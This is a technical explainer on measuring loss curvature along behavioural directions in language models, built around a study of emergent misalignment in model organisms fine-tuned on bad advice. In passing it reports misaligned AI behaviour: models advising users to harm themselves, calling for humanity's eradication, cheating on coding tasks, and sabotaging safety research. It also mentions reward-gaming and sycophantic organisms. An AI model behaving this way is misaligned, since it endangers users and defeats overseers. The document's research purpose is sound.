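# Loss curvature along behavioural directions in language models

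## What a stiff direction is and why it matters for a learned behaviour

A language model computes its predictions from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Small shifts along some combinations of weights change the predictions far more than shifts along others, and these sensitive combinations are called stiff directions. The usual measure of stiffness is the curvature of a loss. Safety researchers have begun to measure curvature along directions tied to a particular behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or speaking as a malicious character. They hope stiffness will help explain how the model acquired the behaviour and how hard it would be to remove.

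### Curvature in a space of weights

A model with N weights is a point in an N-dimensional space. Training moves that point, guided by a loss, which is a number that is low when the model does well at something. In a language model's first phase of training, the loss is the average negative log-probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word).

The gradient g is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training steps against it. The Hessian H is an N-by-N table of second derivatives, which give how fast those slopes themselves change. Take a direction v, meaning a vector of length 1 in weight space, and step a small distance ε along it:

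L(w + εv) ≈ L(w) + ε·gᵀv + ½ε²·vᵀHv

The curvature along v is vᵀHv. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so to second order the curvature alone determines how much a small step of a given size along v raises the loss.

Let a model have two weights, a and b, and loss L(a, b) = 50a² + 0.5b², which is lowest at a = b = 0. The Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 from the minimum along a raises the loss to 0.5, while the same step along b raises it to 0.005, a hundredth as much, so a is stiff and b is flat. A direction can also combine weights, and it can be stiff even when the stiff weight is the smaller part of it. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has curvature 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 1 = 36.64, so a step of 0.1 along it raises the loss to about 0.18.

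In this example a and b are the eigenvectors of the Hessian H, the directions that H stretches without rotating, and the curvatures 100 and 1 are its eigenvalues. Trained networks are a more extreme case, in which the vast majority of eigenvalues are extremely small, as Mao, Griniasty and colleagues note in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025). They trace the pattern to systems biology, where modellers found that the rate constants in their equations could vary by orders of magnitude and still fit the data. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) describes a small neural classifier with about 270,000 weights but only as many stiff directions as classes.

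Curvature also has some connection with what a model can do. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted the lowest-curvature components of a 7-billion-parameter model's weight matrices. The model then recited much less memorised text and got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning held up. Their explanation is that each memorised passage produces sharp curvature in a different direction, so the memorising directions average out to flat over a whole dataset. Curvature therefore depends on the data used to compute the loss as well as on the direction, and the same direction can be stiff on one set of texts and flat on another.

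*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) applies the idea to safety by defining a skill's "alignment sensitivity subspace" as the span of its few stiffest directions. It finds these directions using the Fisher information, which is related to the Hessian and measures how the model's predicted probabilities shift as its weights change. Small weight changes within the subspace do large damage to the skill, while changes outside it are locally harmless. On this view, stiffness is a weakness because fine-tuning that strays into the subspace damages the skill. Stiffness could as easily be seen as protection, since any drift along a stiff direction quickly shows up in the loss.

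### Flat is not the same as degenerate

A flat direction has low curvature, while a degenerate direction has zero curvature, so the loss along it grows more slowly than the square of the distance. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that a network's loss can grow like x⁴ in some directions, rather than like x² as it does around an ordinary minimum. In the most extreme case the loss does not change at all. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes degeneracy in those terms, as the number of ways the weights can vary slightly without changing the loss.

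Three curves show the difference.

| Distance x | Ordinary: x² | Flat: 0.001x² | Degenerate: x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Curvature at x = 0 | 2 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Effect of doubling x | 4 times | 4 times | 16 times |

Close to the minimum, the degenerate curve is the lowest of the three. By x = 0.1 it has overtaken the flat curve, and at x = 1 it is a thousand times higher than the flat curve. Measuring the loss at one distance is therefore not enough to distinguish a flat curve from a degenerate one. They differ in how quickly the loss grows with distance, which the curvature exponent measures. The exponent is 2 for the first two curves, however shallow they are, and 4 for the degenerate curve.

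### Moving weights and moving activations

A direction can be in a model's activations as well as its weights. Modern language models are stacks of layers connected by the residual stream, which holds a vector for each token. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open-weight model that Nadaf (2026) measured in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, has 48 layers, and its vector has 5,120 entries. Each layer adds to the vector through two weight matrices, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the feed-forward block. The numbers in the residual stream are activations, which exist only while the model processes a text, whereas the weights persist from one text to the next.

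An experimenter can change either the activations or the weights along a direction u. To change the activations, one adds a vector αu to the residual stream at some layer as the model runs, and this change is the same size for any text. To change the weights, one can replace a matrix W with W + ε·u·aᵀ, which changes the matrix's output on an input x by ε(aᵀx)u. This change also points along u, but its size depends on how much of the direction a the input contains, and it is zero if the input contains none. Specifying the weight change therefore requires an input direction as well as an output direction.

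The matrix u·aᵀ has rank one, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a few such matrices. It freezes the original matrix and learns an update ΔW = s·B·A, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and s is a fixed scale. For a square matrix of width 5,120, full fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts about 330,000. LoRA is convenient for this kind of research because the columns of B span all the output directions the update can use, so anyone can read from B where the fine-tune changed the model.

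A behavioural direction is one along which movement strengthens or weakens a behaviour. The common way to find one in activations is to take a difference of means. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method for persona vectors, subtracting the model's average activations when it does not show a trait from the average when it does. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted three models to play 275 characters and averaged the residual stream over each character's answers. They then took the difference between the model's default assistant voice and the average of the characters. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more ready to take on other characters fully. Pushing activations this way gives the best evidence that a direction affects behaviour, since a difference of means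 alone shows only that the activations encode the trait.

### Emergent misalignment and its organisms

The persona in Nadaf's measurement comes from an odd finding about fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including advice to users to electrocute themselves and calls for the eradication of humanity. The paper defines this effect, called emergent misalignment, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning, extends to prompts and content outside the training domain, and does not come merely from a loss of competence. Nadaf describes a control in which the same vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad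 misalignment disappeared.

How often the effect appears depends on the model, the training data and the questions. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and got a consistent effect in only two, both above 200 billion parameters. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model broadly fits their finding. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, no more than after training on the educational version. Training on openly bad advice has a stronger effect on this model, and one published fine-tune gave misaligned answers 27.9% of the time, though on a wider set of questions.

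That fine-tune is an organism, short for model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately made misbehave so that they can study it. Nadaf uses three organisms released by Turner and colleagues. All are LoRA fine-tunes, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the medical set contains 7,049 examples, with a matching set of good answers. Other researchers have made organisms that game their reward and organisms that flatter, the latter from only about 20 examples (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026).

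### The misalignment margin

The usual way to score a model organism is to sample answers, have another model grade them, and count the share that fall below some threshold. This is a crude way to measure small changes. Nadaf's untouched model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples, so the measured rate is zero where one would want to detect the first small change. A thresholded count also has no gradient.

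Nadaf's main readout is instead the misalignment margin. For a prompt q, fix one misaligned answer a⁺ and one aligned answer a⁻ of about the same length, and compute

M = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)

The margin is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of −3 nats means that the model gives the misaligned answer about one-twentieth the probability of the aligned one. The untouched model's margin averages −79.4 nats over 195 pairs of answers. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so an 80-nat gap between 100-token answers averages only 0.8 nats per token. The margins range from −328 to +133 nats. On a few prompts, the untouched model gives the misaligned answer the higher probability, although it never produced such an answer when sampled, so changes in the margin are more informative than its sign.

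Both answers in a pair come from the organisms. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin would partly have reflected a difference in writing style. One weakness is that the pairs reflect one grader's idea of misalignment. Another is that the margin can rise just because the aligned answer has become less likely.

### The prediction of a degenerate direction

Domingues and colleagues say it is contested why training on one topic changes a model's behaviour on every topic. Nadaf sorts the explanations into two families. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever weights serve the narrow task, and broad misalignment is a by-product because some of those weights also govern unrelated behaviour. On the inference account, the bad data is evidence about who is writing. The model has an internal variable for the kind of author it is imitating, and fine-tuning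 shifts that variable towards a reckless or malicious author. The shift affects behaviour on every topic because the model uses the variable everywhere. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives the inference account of why training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the wider effect went away, presumably because cheating on request is weak evidence about character.

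Some evidence hints that training produces the broad change easily. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports work in which organisms trained on different narrow datasets ended up with nearly the same direction in the residual stream. It also reports that the same group later argued that the broad solution is easier for the optimiser to reach than the narrow one.

Nadaf argues that the inference account, in its strongest form, explains geometrically why fine-tuning can shift a persona so easily. The original model's loss is degenerate along the direction that changes the persona, meaning that it has no second-order term. (Nadaf calls this "flat".) The intuition is that changing the persona changes who is speaking but not what comes next in ordinary text. Suppose fine-tuning pulls the weights along a direction with a constant force of 0.0001, and the original loss pulls them back. With an ordinary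 loss of ½x², the weights settle 0.0001 from where they started. With a degenerate loss of x⁴, they settle about 0.03 away, nearly 300 times as far. A faint suggestion in the data would therefore be enough to move the persona a long way. A developer might try to prevent this by penalising changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text, but the penalty would stay close to zero until the persona had already moved.

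The inference account does not require this. A model could have an author variable along ordinary directions, and a weak pull would also move the weights some distance along a direction with merely low curvature. A test therefore has to measure the exponent and the amount of curvature separately, using a behavioural loss, which is lowest when the model behaves like a chosen reference (here, the untouched model).

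Nadaf found that none of the measured directions was degenerate and that the weight directions the three organisms had used were unusually stiff, with about seven times the total curvature of a random set. The implications of this stiffness for removing the behaviour are disputed.

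## Choosing the directions and the random control

Curvature differs sevenfold between eight weight directions that fine-tuning used and eight random ones, so what this means depends on how both sets were chosen. Nadaf worked with a set of directions in the activations, called the carrier, and a set in the weights, called the write core. The sevenfold figure applies only to the write core, although Nadaf ties the carrier more directly to a persona.

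### One answer read as two authors

The carrier comes from the untouched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with no fine-tuning and no gradients. Nadaf extracts it in four steps.

1. The model answers a user's question under a neutral system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation. The prompt asks for a direct, concise answer and does not describe the speaker.
2. The model then reads that same answer twice. One system prompt describes "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other describes a careful and helpful writer. The model generates nothing new in either pass.
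3. At each layer, Nadaf averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens in each pass and subtracts the careful average from the reckless one.
4. Nadaf stacks these differences for many questions and keeps the top singular vectors, the few perpendicular directions that capture as much as possible of the stack's total squared length.

The answer's tokens are identical in both passes, so the difference cannot come from what the answer says, though it could come from the wording and length of the system prompts. As with any difference of means, showing that these directions affect behaviour requires separate experiments that add or remove the carrier.

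Nadaf repeats the procedure in four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), with 12 questions and 12 pairs of descriptions in each. Using all 24 layers from 12 to 35 gives 288 differences per domain, which Nadaf reduces to four directions. For comparison, Nadaf applies the same procedure to two other contrasts, one in style (such as formal against casual or terse against florid) and one in topic.

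The carrier is a per-layer version, with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The overlap figures below come from the closely related subspaces that pool 24 layers, so they do not directly measure the overlap of the exact directions that the experiments add and remove.

### Overlap between domains

If the model has one general notion of a reckless author, the four domains should give similar subspaces. Let U and V be two subspaces of dimension k, each written as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. Their overlap is

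Ω = (1/k)·‖UᵀV‖²

where the double bars mean that one squares every entry of the matrix and adds them up. Ω is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A random subspace overlaps a fixed one slightly by chance. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. With axes aligned to it, a fixed k-dimensional subspace contains k of these coordinates, so it captures k/d of the vector's squared length on average. A random k-dimensional subspace has k orthonormal basis vectors, so the expected total is k²/d, and dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/d. For four directions in a residual stream of width 5,120, this is 4/5120, or about 0.00078.

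The persona subspaces overlap at 0.513 on average, 657 times the chance value. Across the six pairs of domains, the overlap ranges from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. Including code matters because emergent misalignment first appeared in models trained on code.

The ratio of 657 is less impressive than it looks, because chance overlap is so low that any contrast which consistently shifts the activations will far exceed it. The topic subspaces overlap at 0.455, which is 583 times chance, and the style subspaces at 0.801, more than 1,000 times chance. The persona overlap does show that the model responds to descriptions of a reckless author in much the same way across domains, but not that persona is special in this respect.

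The baseline Nadaf gives for a second figure is too low. Nadaf merges the four persona subspaces into a shared core of eight directions, which captures 89 to 94% of each domain's subspace, and again lists 0.00078 as the chance value. But the core is built from those same subspaces, which have 16 directions between them, so the best eight directions would capture half of the total even if the four subspaces were completely unrelated. The fair comparison is therefore about 92% against 50%, which still supports a shared structure.

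Chance values can also be too low when the analysis itself creates similarity. In another test, Nadaf compared how the three organisms had shifted the model's activations. The similarity expected by chance was 0.014, but random adapters put through the same analysis scored 0.11. The organisms scored 0.90, which is well above even the random adapters' score.

### Persona against style and topic

Style overlaps with itself across domains more than persona does, so persona might be just one kind of style. A formal register looks much the same in medicine and in code, so a high overlap could mean only that a contrast is superficial. To test whether persona is a kind of style, Nadaf measured containment, which applies the same formula to the eight-direction cores of two different contrasts. The chance value is now 8/5120, or 0.0016.

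The persona core's containment is 0.182 in the style core and 0.097 in the topic core, both below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance. About 82% of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core, and about 90% lies outside the topic core. Persona and style share the equivalent of about one and a half directions out of eight (0.182 × 8 ≈ 1.5), which matches Nadaf's observation that only one or two of the eight angles between the cores show appreciable overlap.

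Persona is distinct from style as measured here but not independent of it, since 0.182 is more than 100 times the value expected by chance. The result also depends on the prompts, because other descriptions of style could have produced a core that contained more of the persona.

The carrier is also similar to the assistant direction that Lu and colleagues described, which separates the model's default voice from other characters. The two directions have a mean cosine of 0.565, whereas random directions would typically have about 0.014. Part of the carrier may therefore represent whether the model is speaking in its default voice, rather than recklessness in particular.

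### Building the write core

Nadaf builds the write core from the B matrices of the three organisms' LoRA updates. The columns of these matrices are output directions. For each organism, Nadaf takes the two matrices per layer that write into the residual stream, again in layers 12 to 35, which makes 48 matrices. Each has 32 columns, so stacking them gives 1,536 columns per organism. Nadaf keeps the top four singular vectors of each stack, combines the three sets into 12 columns, and keeps the top eight directions of those, w₁ to w₈.

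Each output direction must be paired with an input direction. Nadaf takes the input directions from the same LoRA factors, using those along which the organisms wrote. For a single update ΔW and output direction w, the natural choice is ΔWᵀw, the input direction that determines how much the update writes along w.

Each direction in the write core is then a set of 48 rank-one matrices:

wⱼ·aⱼ₁ᵀ, wⱼ·aⱼ₂ᵀ, …, wⱼ·aⱼ₄₈ᵀ

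The changes to the 48 matrices share the output direction wⱼ, but each has its own input direction. Nadaf scales the changes together so that their squared entries add up to 1 across all 48 matrices. Moving a distance ε along direction j changes all the matrices at once.

At most four of the eight directions in this core, which Nadaf calls shared, can lie in all three organisms' subspaces, because each subspace has only four dimensions. The remaining directions, at least four, must come from one or two organisms or combine directions from different organisms.

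Finding the write core also requires the trained organisms, not just the original model, whereas one can extract the carrier without training a misaligned model. The write core's curvature is a property of the original model, measured at the original weights, but along directions identified through later training.

### No measured link between the two

Nadaf never measured the overlap between the carrier and the write core. This would have been easy, since the carrier's directions and the write core's output directions are vectors in the same 5,120-dimensional residual stream, and the containment formula would apply almost unchanged. Nadaf computed only one quantity for both, the curvature exponent. It is 2 for each, but it is also 2 for random directions, so the match is not evidence that the two are related. Nadaf acknowledges that treating them as one structure is an interpretation.

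The closest evidence is a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues, which Nadaf discusses. They compared a misalignment direction in the activations with the output direction of a rank-one fine-tune that causes misalignment. The cosine was 0.04, only slightly more than random directions would give. But by layer 40, the changes in the activations had converged to a cosine of 0.42. Later layers can evidently turn a push in one direction into movement along another.

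Low overlap between Nadaf's write core and carrier would therefore not rule out a causal link, although high overlap would be good evidence for one. Until someone measures the overlap, the sevenfold figure is evidence that the write core is stiff, but not that the carrier is.

### The matched random core

To judge whether the write core is unusually stiff, Nadaf builds a random core from eight random perpendicular output directions, each paired with random input directions for the same 48 matrices. Nadaf scales each set to the same norm as in the write core and measures both cores with the same behavioural loss.

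The random control core has the same rank, location and norm as the write core. A difference between them therefore can't be explained by the write core's changes being larger, or by a disturbance to the model's predictions that any low-rank change to those layers would cause.

Nadaf accurately describes the random core as differing from the write core only in where it points, but that includes several differences. The random core has different input and output directions, and it did not come from training. The recipe also doesn't make it divide its norm among the 48 matrices as the organisms did. Any of these differences could make the write core stiffer, and only some of them relate to a persona.

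### What a random direction should give

The expected curvature of a random direction has a simple formula. Let F be the Fisher information, which serves as the Hessian of the behavioural loss, and let v be a random unit vector in a space of n weights. Expanding vᵀFv gives terms in vᵢvⱼ. Those with two different coordinates average to zero, because each coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, and each vᵢ² averages 1/n. So

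E[vᵀFv] = Tr(F)/n

where the trace Tr(F) is the sum of F's diagonal entries, and also the sum of its eigenvalues. A random direction therefore has the average curvature of the whole space. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves the corresponding result for the loss: a random step of small length η costs η²·Tr(F)/2n on average. The random core is not a fully random direction, but since its input and output directions are random and independent, the same kind of average applies within the matrices it changes.

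In a trained network, this average is far below the curvature of the stiffest directions. Suppose a model has a million weights, with ten eigenvalues of 1,000 and the rest equal to 0.001. The trace is about 11,000, so a random direction has a curvature of about 0.011. The curvature along each of the ten stiff directions is about 90,000 times larger.

### Training selects stiff directions

We should expect the directions that a fine-tune uses to have higher loss curvature than average, whatever the fine-tune teaches. A weight change that leaves every prediction the same cannot reduce the loss, so the gradient has no component along it. The gradient tends to be large along changes that strongly affect predictions.

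If a new task has the same Hessian H but its minimum lies a small displacement s away from the current weights, the first gradient step is proportional to Hs. This multiplies each component of s by the curvature in that direction, so stiff directions dominate the step. If s is equally likely to point anywhere, the typical curvature along the step is about Tr(H³)/Tr(H²), whatever the task is. In the million-weight example, this is 1,000, compared with 0.011 for a random direction.

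Real fine-tuning is less extreme. The organisms' recipe uses a version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step so that weights with small gradients still move. Longer training also gives movement along the flatter directions time to catch up. Nadaf measured curvature on texts other than the fine-tuning data, where the same directions may be less stiff. We therefore cannot use the example to predict how much stiffer than random directions an ordinary fine-tune's directions should be. A factor of seven could be more or less than ordinary training produces.

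Two findings suggest that random directions are a poor stand-in for ordinary training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* models harmless fine-tuning as a random step, then rejects the model because it predicts that such fine-tuning should almost never damage safety, and in practice it often does. Nadaf measured the cosine between the first training step on various datasets and the direction that most increases the misalignment margin. It was about 0.019 for insecure code and 0.000003 for a random direction, but 0.024 for harmless chat data. Comparing insecure code only with the random direction would therefore make it look remarkable, even though harmless data scored higher. That test measured a slope rather than a curvature, but the same problem could affect the write core.

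The obvious remedy is to build a second write core from harmless fine-tunes and measure its curvature in the same way. Nadaf did not do this, but lists it as the missing test of whether selection explains the stiffness. Much of the material already exists, since the bad medical advice has a matching set of good advice and Nadaf had trained the model on a harmless mixture of four datasets. That mixture raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115 nats, compared with 128 for a mixture of bad data. Most of the increase therefore did not depend on the data being bad, and the same might be true of the stiffness. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recommends matched harmless controls for the same reason in its proposals for tracking how fine-tuning changes a model's personas.

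If the harmless core were also about seven times as stiff as random directions, the stiffness would be a general feature of training. If its stiffness were close to that of random directions, training on bad advice would have moved the model along unusually stiff directions. That would be much better evidence of a link to the persona, but still not proof, because the model may also assign bad advice a lower probability than good advice, which could explain the difference.

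### The input side

Another problem is that the random core randomises both the input and output directions, so some of the write core's stiffness could come from the inputs alone. No experiment has tested this possibility.

Adding ε·w·aᵀ to a weight matrix changes its output, and the average squared size of that change is ε²·aᵀCa, where C is the average of xxᵀ over real inputs x. This size depends on the choice of a because real activations are spread very unevenly, with some directions carrying much more of the signal than others.

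Suppose the inputs have 5,120 dimensions and a single direction carries 10% of their total squared size. A random a would be nearly orthogonal to that direction. An a with a cosine of 0.11 to it would make the average squared shift about seven times as large as a random a would. Near the minimum, the behavioural loss grows with the square of the shift, so this alone could account for a sevenfold difference in curvature.

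Training tends to produce input directions of this kind. On each token, a matrix's gradient is an error vector multiplied by xᵀ, so the update is built from inputs that occurred in training. LoRA weakens this effect, because its A matrix starts out random and may not move far, but does not remove it. Even if only B were trained, one step of plain gradient descent at rank 32 would give an input direction whose expected squared overlap with the input pattern driving the step is 32 times that of a random direction.

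The 48 matrices can also reinforce one another. Every direction in either core pushes the residual stream along a single w from 48 places. In the random core, each push is about as likely to be positive as negative, so many of them cancel. In the write core, the pushes may tend to have the same sign on a given token. If we ignore what later layers do to the pushes, 48 equal pushes with the same sign have a combined squared size 48 times that of 48 pushes with random signs. An average correlation of only 0.13 between the pushes would make the combined squared size seven times as large as with random signs.

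These calculations show only that the input side could explain the result. One could test this without new training by keeping the organisms' input directions, replacing the eight output directions with random ones, and measuring the curvature again. If the new core were as stiff as the write core, the output directions would have contributed little.

### Five controls, from weakest to strongest

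Nadaf notes a related gap in the experiments that removed the carrier from the activations, where the random subspace had as many directions as the carrier but held a much smaller share of the activations. A usage-matched control would remove that difference. For the write core, it would use random input directions chosen to shift the outputs as much, on average, as the organisms' own directions do.

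Reusing the organisms' input directions is an even stricter control, because it reproduces the size and sign of every push on every token. The harmless fine-tune is the strictest control, because training would have selected both its input and output directions.

| Control | What it consists of | What it rules out | Done for the write core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random unit direction across all the weights | The loss is equally stiff everywhere | No, but the next control is stricter |
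| Norm-matched | Random inputs and outputs in the same 48 matrices, with the same rank and norm | The size, rank or location of the change explains the stiffness | Yes |
| Usage-matched | The same, with inputs chosen to shift the outputs as much on average | The write core is stiffer only because it shifts the outputs further | No |
| Shared-input | The organisms' own inputs with random outputs | The input side explains the stiffness, including pushes that add up across layers | No |
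| Benign fine-tune | A write core built the same way from harmless fine-tunes | Any fine-tuning would select directions this stiff | No |

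## Choosing the loss and estimating its curvature

Each of those controls compares one curvature with another, and every curvature is defined for a particular loss. A released model is not at a minimum of next-token loss on ordinary text, the obvious choice, because developers train it after pretraining to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which changes its weights to suit a different goal.

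Away from a minimum, the slope term in the expansion does not vanish. Suppose the loss has slope 0.01 and curvature 1 along some direction. A step of 0.001 changes the loss by 0.00001 through the slope but by only 0.0000005 through the curvature. The loss then seems to grow in proportion to the distance, and a fitted exponent would be close to 1 whatever the curvature. Averaging the changes at ε and −ε cancels the slope, which gives a principled way to estimate the curvature, although Nadaf argues that there is no principled way to separate the two terms. But the exponent describes how a loss rises from its minimum, so estimating it requires a loss whose minimum is at the starting weights.

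### A loss that is zero at the start

Nadaf's behavioural loss compares the model with its own untouched copy. For two probability distributions p and q over the next token, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over all tokens y. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If p gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.0204 nats. Nadaf takes p from the original weights w and q from the moved weights w + d, then averages over the positions in a fixed set of texts. The resulting loss L(d) is exactly zero at d = 0 and never negative, so the untouched model is at a minimum by construction.

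Its curvature follows from expanding log q(y) around the original weights. Let s(y) be the gradient of log p(y) and K(y) its matrix of second derivatives. Then

log q(y) ≈ log p(y) + dᵀs(y) + ½dᵀK(y)d

The divergence is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over tokens drawn from p, so

KL(p‖q) ≈ −dᵀE[s] − ½dᵀE[K]d

The first term is zero. Since s = ∇p/p, its average is Σ∇p(y), the gradient of the total probability, and the total is always 1. For the second term, differentiating ∇p/p gives K = ∇²p/p − s·sᵀ. The average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason, which leaves E[K] = −E[s·sᵀ]. Hence

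L(d) ≈ ½dᵀFd, with F = E[s·sᵀ]

where F is the Fisher information, averaged over the texts. The error is of order d³.

Along a unit direction v, the curvature vᵀFv equals E[(vᵀs)²], the average squared rate at which a token's log-probability changes. It is zero only if no token's log-probability has any slope along v at any position in the texts. The probabilities then change by order ε², and the divergence, which is quadratic in those changes, grows with an exponent of at least 4. Because exact degeneracy requires every slope to be zero, we should expect an exponent of 2 along almost any direction.

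Experiments have to determine how large a step can be before the second-order approximation becomes inaccurate. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested a similar approximation of next-token loss in a model with 150 million parameters. At ten points in training, they replaced the loss with its approximation and continued training for another 10% of the run. When they started from the halfway point, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the run. When they started from the last two points, it stayed that accurate for between 5.8% and the full 10%. This supports second-order reasoning about fully trained models, though their model was about a hundredth the size of Nadaf's.

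### What the KL loss leaves out

F does not specifically measure misalignment. The loss rises whether the model starts giving dangerous advice or switches to British spelling. To second order, it rises equally for steps of ε and −ε, so it does not distinguish a more reckless model from a more careful one. A separate measurement is needed to tell whether a change along a stiff direction is for the worse.

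The choice of texts matters too. Nadaf chose this loss to test whether the persona can change without affecting the predictions, which is possible only on texts where the author's character makes little difference. A move that greatly changes the model's advice to users might barely change its predictions on an encyclopaedia article.

### Alternative losses

One remedy is to average the loss over a narrower set of texts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the same KL loss but averages it only over harmful prompts, which its aligned model refuses. Changes in the model's predictions on unrelated text don't affect this loss, but rewording a refusal still raises it.

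*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* defines its loss as the fall in the average log-probability of safe answers. For clarity, the paper assumes that the safe answers have exactly the same distribution as the model's own answers, which makes this fall equal to the KL divergence. Otherwise, the slope term is no longer zero, and some steps make the safe answers more likely.

In their experiments, both papers compute gradients on fixed safe answers instead of answers sampled from the model. This gives the empirical Fisher, which can differ greatly from F. For example, suppose a model refuses with probability r = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is a single weight, and otherwise complies. The Fisher information for x is r(1 − r), while the empirical Fisher with refusal as the fixed answer is (1 − r)².

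| Probability of refusing | Fisher information | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Raising this model's refusal rate from 1% to 99% through training would shrink the empirical Fisher by a factor of nearly 10,000, but the true curvature would be the same at both rates.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measure curvature in the activations. Their loss is the negative log-probability of one target token at the start of the answer, such as "I" for refusals that begin "I can't". It is cheap to compute, but an answer that begins with "I" may still go on to comply. They split the Hessian of this loss into two terms:

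H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + remainder

Here J gives the sensitivity of the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) to the activations. The first term, called the Gauss–Newton term, does not contain the target token at all. It is just the Fisher information for the first token. The target enters only through the remainder, which weights the second derivatives of the logits by the prediction error. (For the KL loss this error is zero at the start, so the remainder vanishes.)

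If the first term dominates, as Azizi and colleagues say it typically does, the stiff directions depend mainly on the model and the prompts, and little on the choice of behaviour. In one test, they replaced the single target with 6 to 8 tokens for each side of the behaviour. The new stiff subspace had a principal-angle cosine of 0.61 with the old one. They take this as evidence of robustness, but the target could still matter quite a lot.

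The misalignment margin M is the most specific of these measures. It has no minimum at the starting weights, because a small step in one direction raises it and a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. One could use the squared change, (M − M₀)², where M₀ is the starting value. This loss is zero at the starting weights, and its curvature there along v is 2(vᵀ∇M)². Averaging this curvature over Nadaf's 195 pairs of answers would show whether the write core is stiff for misalignment in particular. Nadaf measured curvature only with the KL loss.

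### Fitting the curvature exponent

To measure the exponent along a direction, Nadaf moves the weights by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 units and computes the average KL divergence on 64 texts of 512 tokens at each distance. If the loss L depends on the distance ε as L = c·ε^β, then log L = log c + β·log ε, so β is the slope of log L against log ε, which Nadaf fits by least squares. The fit excludes points with a loss below 10⁻⁸, because accumulated rounding error dominates there. If fewer than three points remain, the program marks the direction as unreadable.

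The table gives invented losses for three directions, in units of 10⁻⁸.

| Distance | Ordinary | Quartic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.08 (dropped) | 0.66 (dropped) |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 81 | 320 | 200 |
| 4 | 330 | 5,120 | 2,720 |
| Growth per doubling | 3.8 to 4.1 times | 16 times | 6 to 14 times |
| Fitted exponent | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.26 |

For the ordinary direction, the base-2 logarithms of the distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The least-squares slope is then

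β = [2·log₂(330/1.3) + log₂(81/5.0)]/10 = (2 × 7.99 + 4.02)/10 = 2.00

The mixed losses come from the curve 10⁻⁷(ε² + ε⁴). Its exponent at the minimum is 2, but the fit gives 3.26 because the quartic term dominates as the distance grows. Under a true power law, the loss would grow by the same ratio each time the distance doubled, but here the ratio changes. Nadaf checked this ratio for every direction in the write core and found it within 5% of 4.

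The fitted exponent therefore reflects the power that dominates between 0.25 and 4, which is more useful than the exact behaviour at zero. A direction with a tiny quadratic term and a large quartic one would be degenerate for practical purposes, and its fitted exponent would be close to 4. If the predictions never changed along a direction, every point would fall below the floor and the direction would be classed as unreadable.

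For the write core, Nadaf reports the median of eight exponents. All eight were within 5% of 2, so the median is not masking a degenerate direction.

### The planted controls

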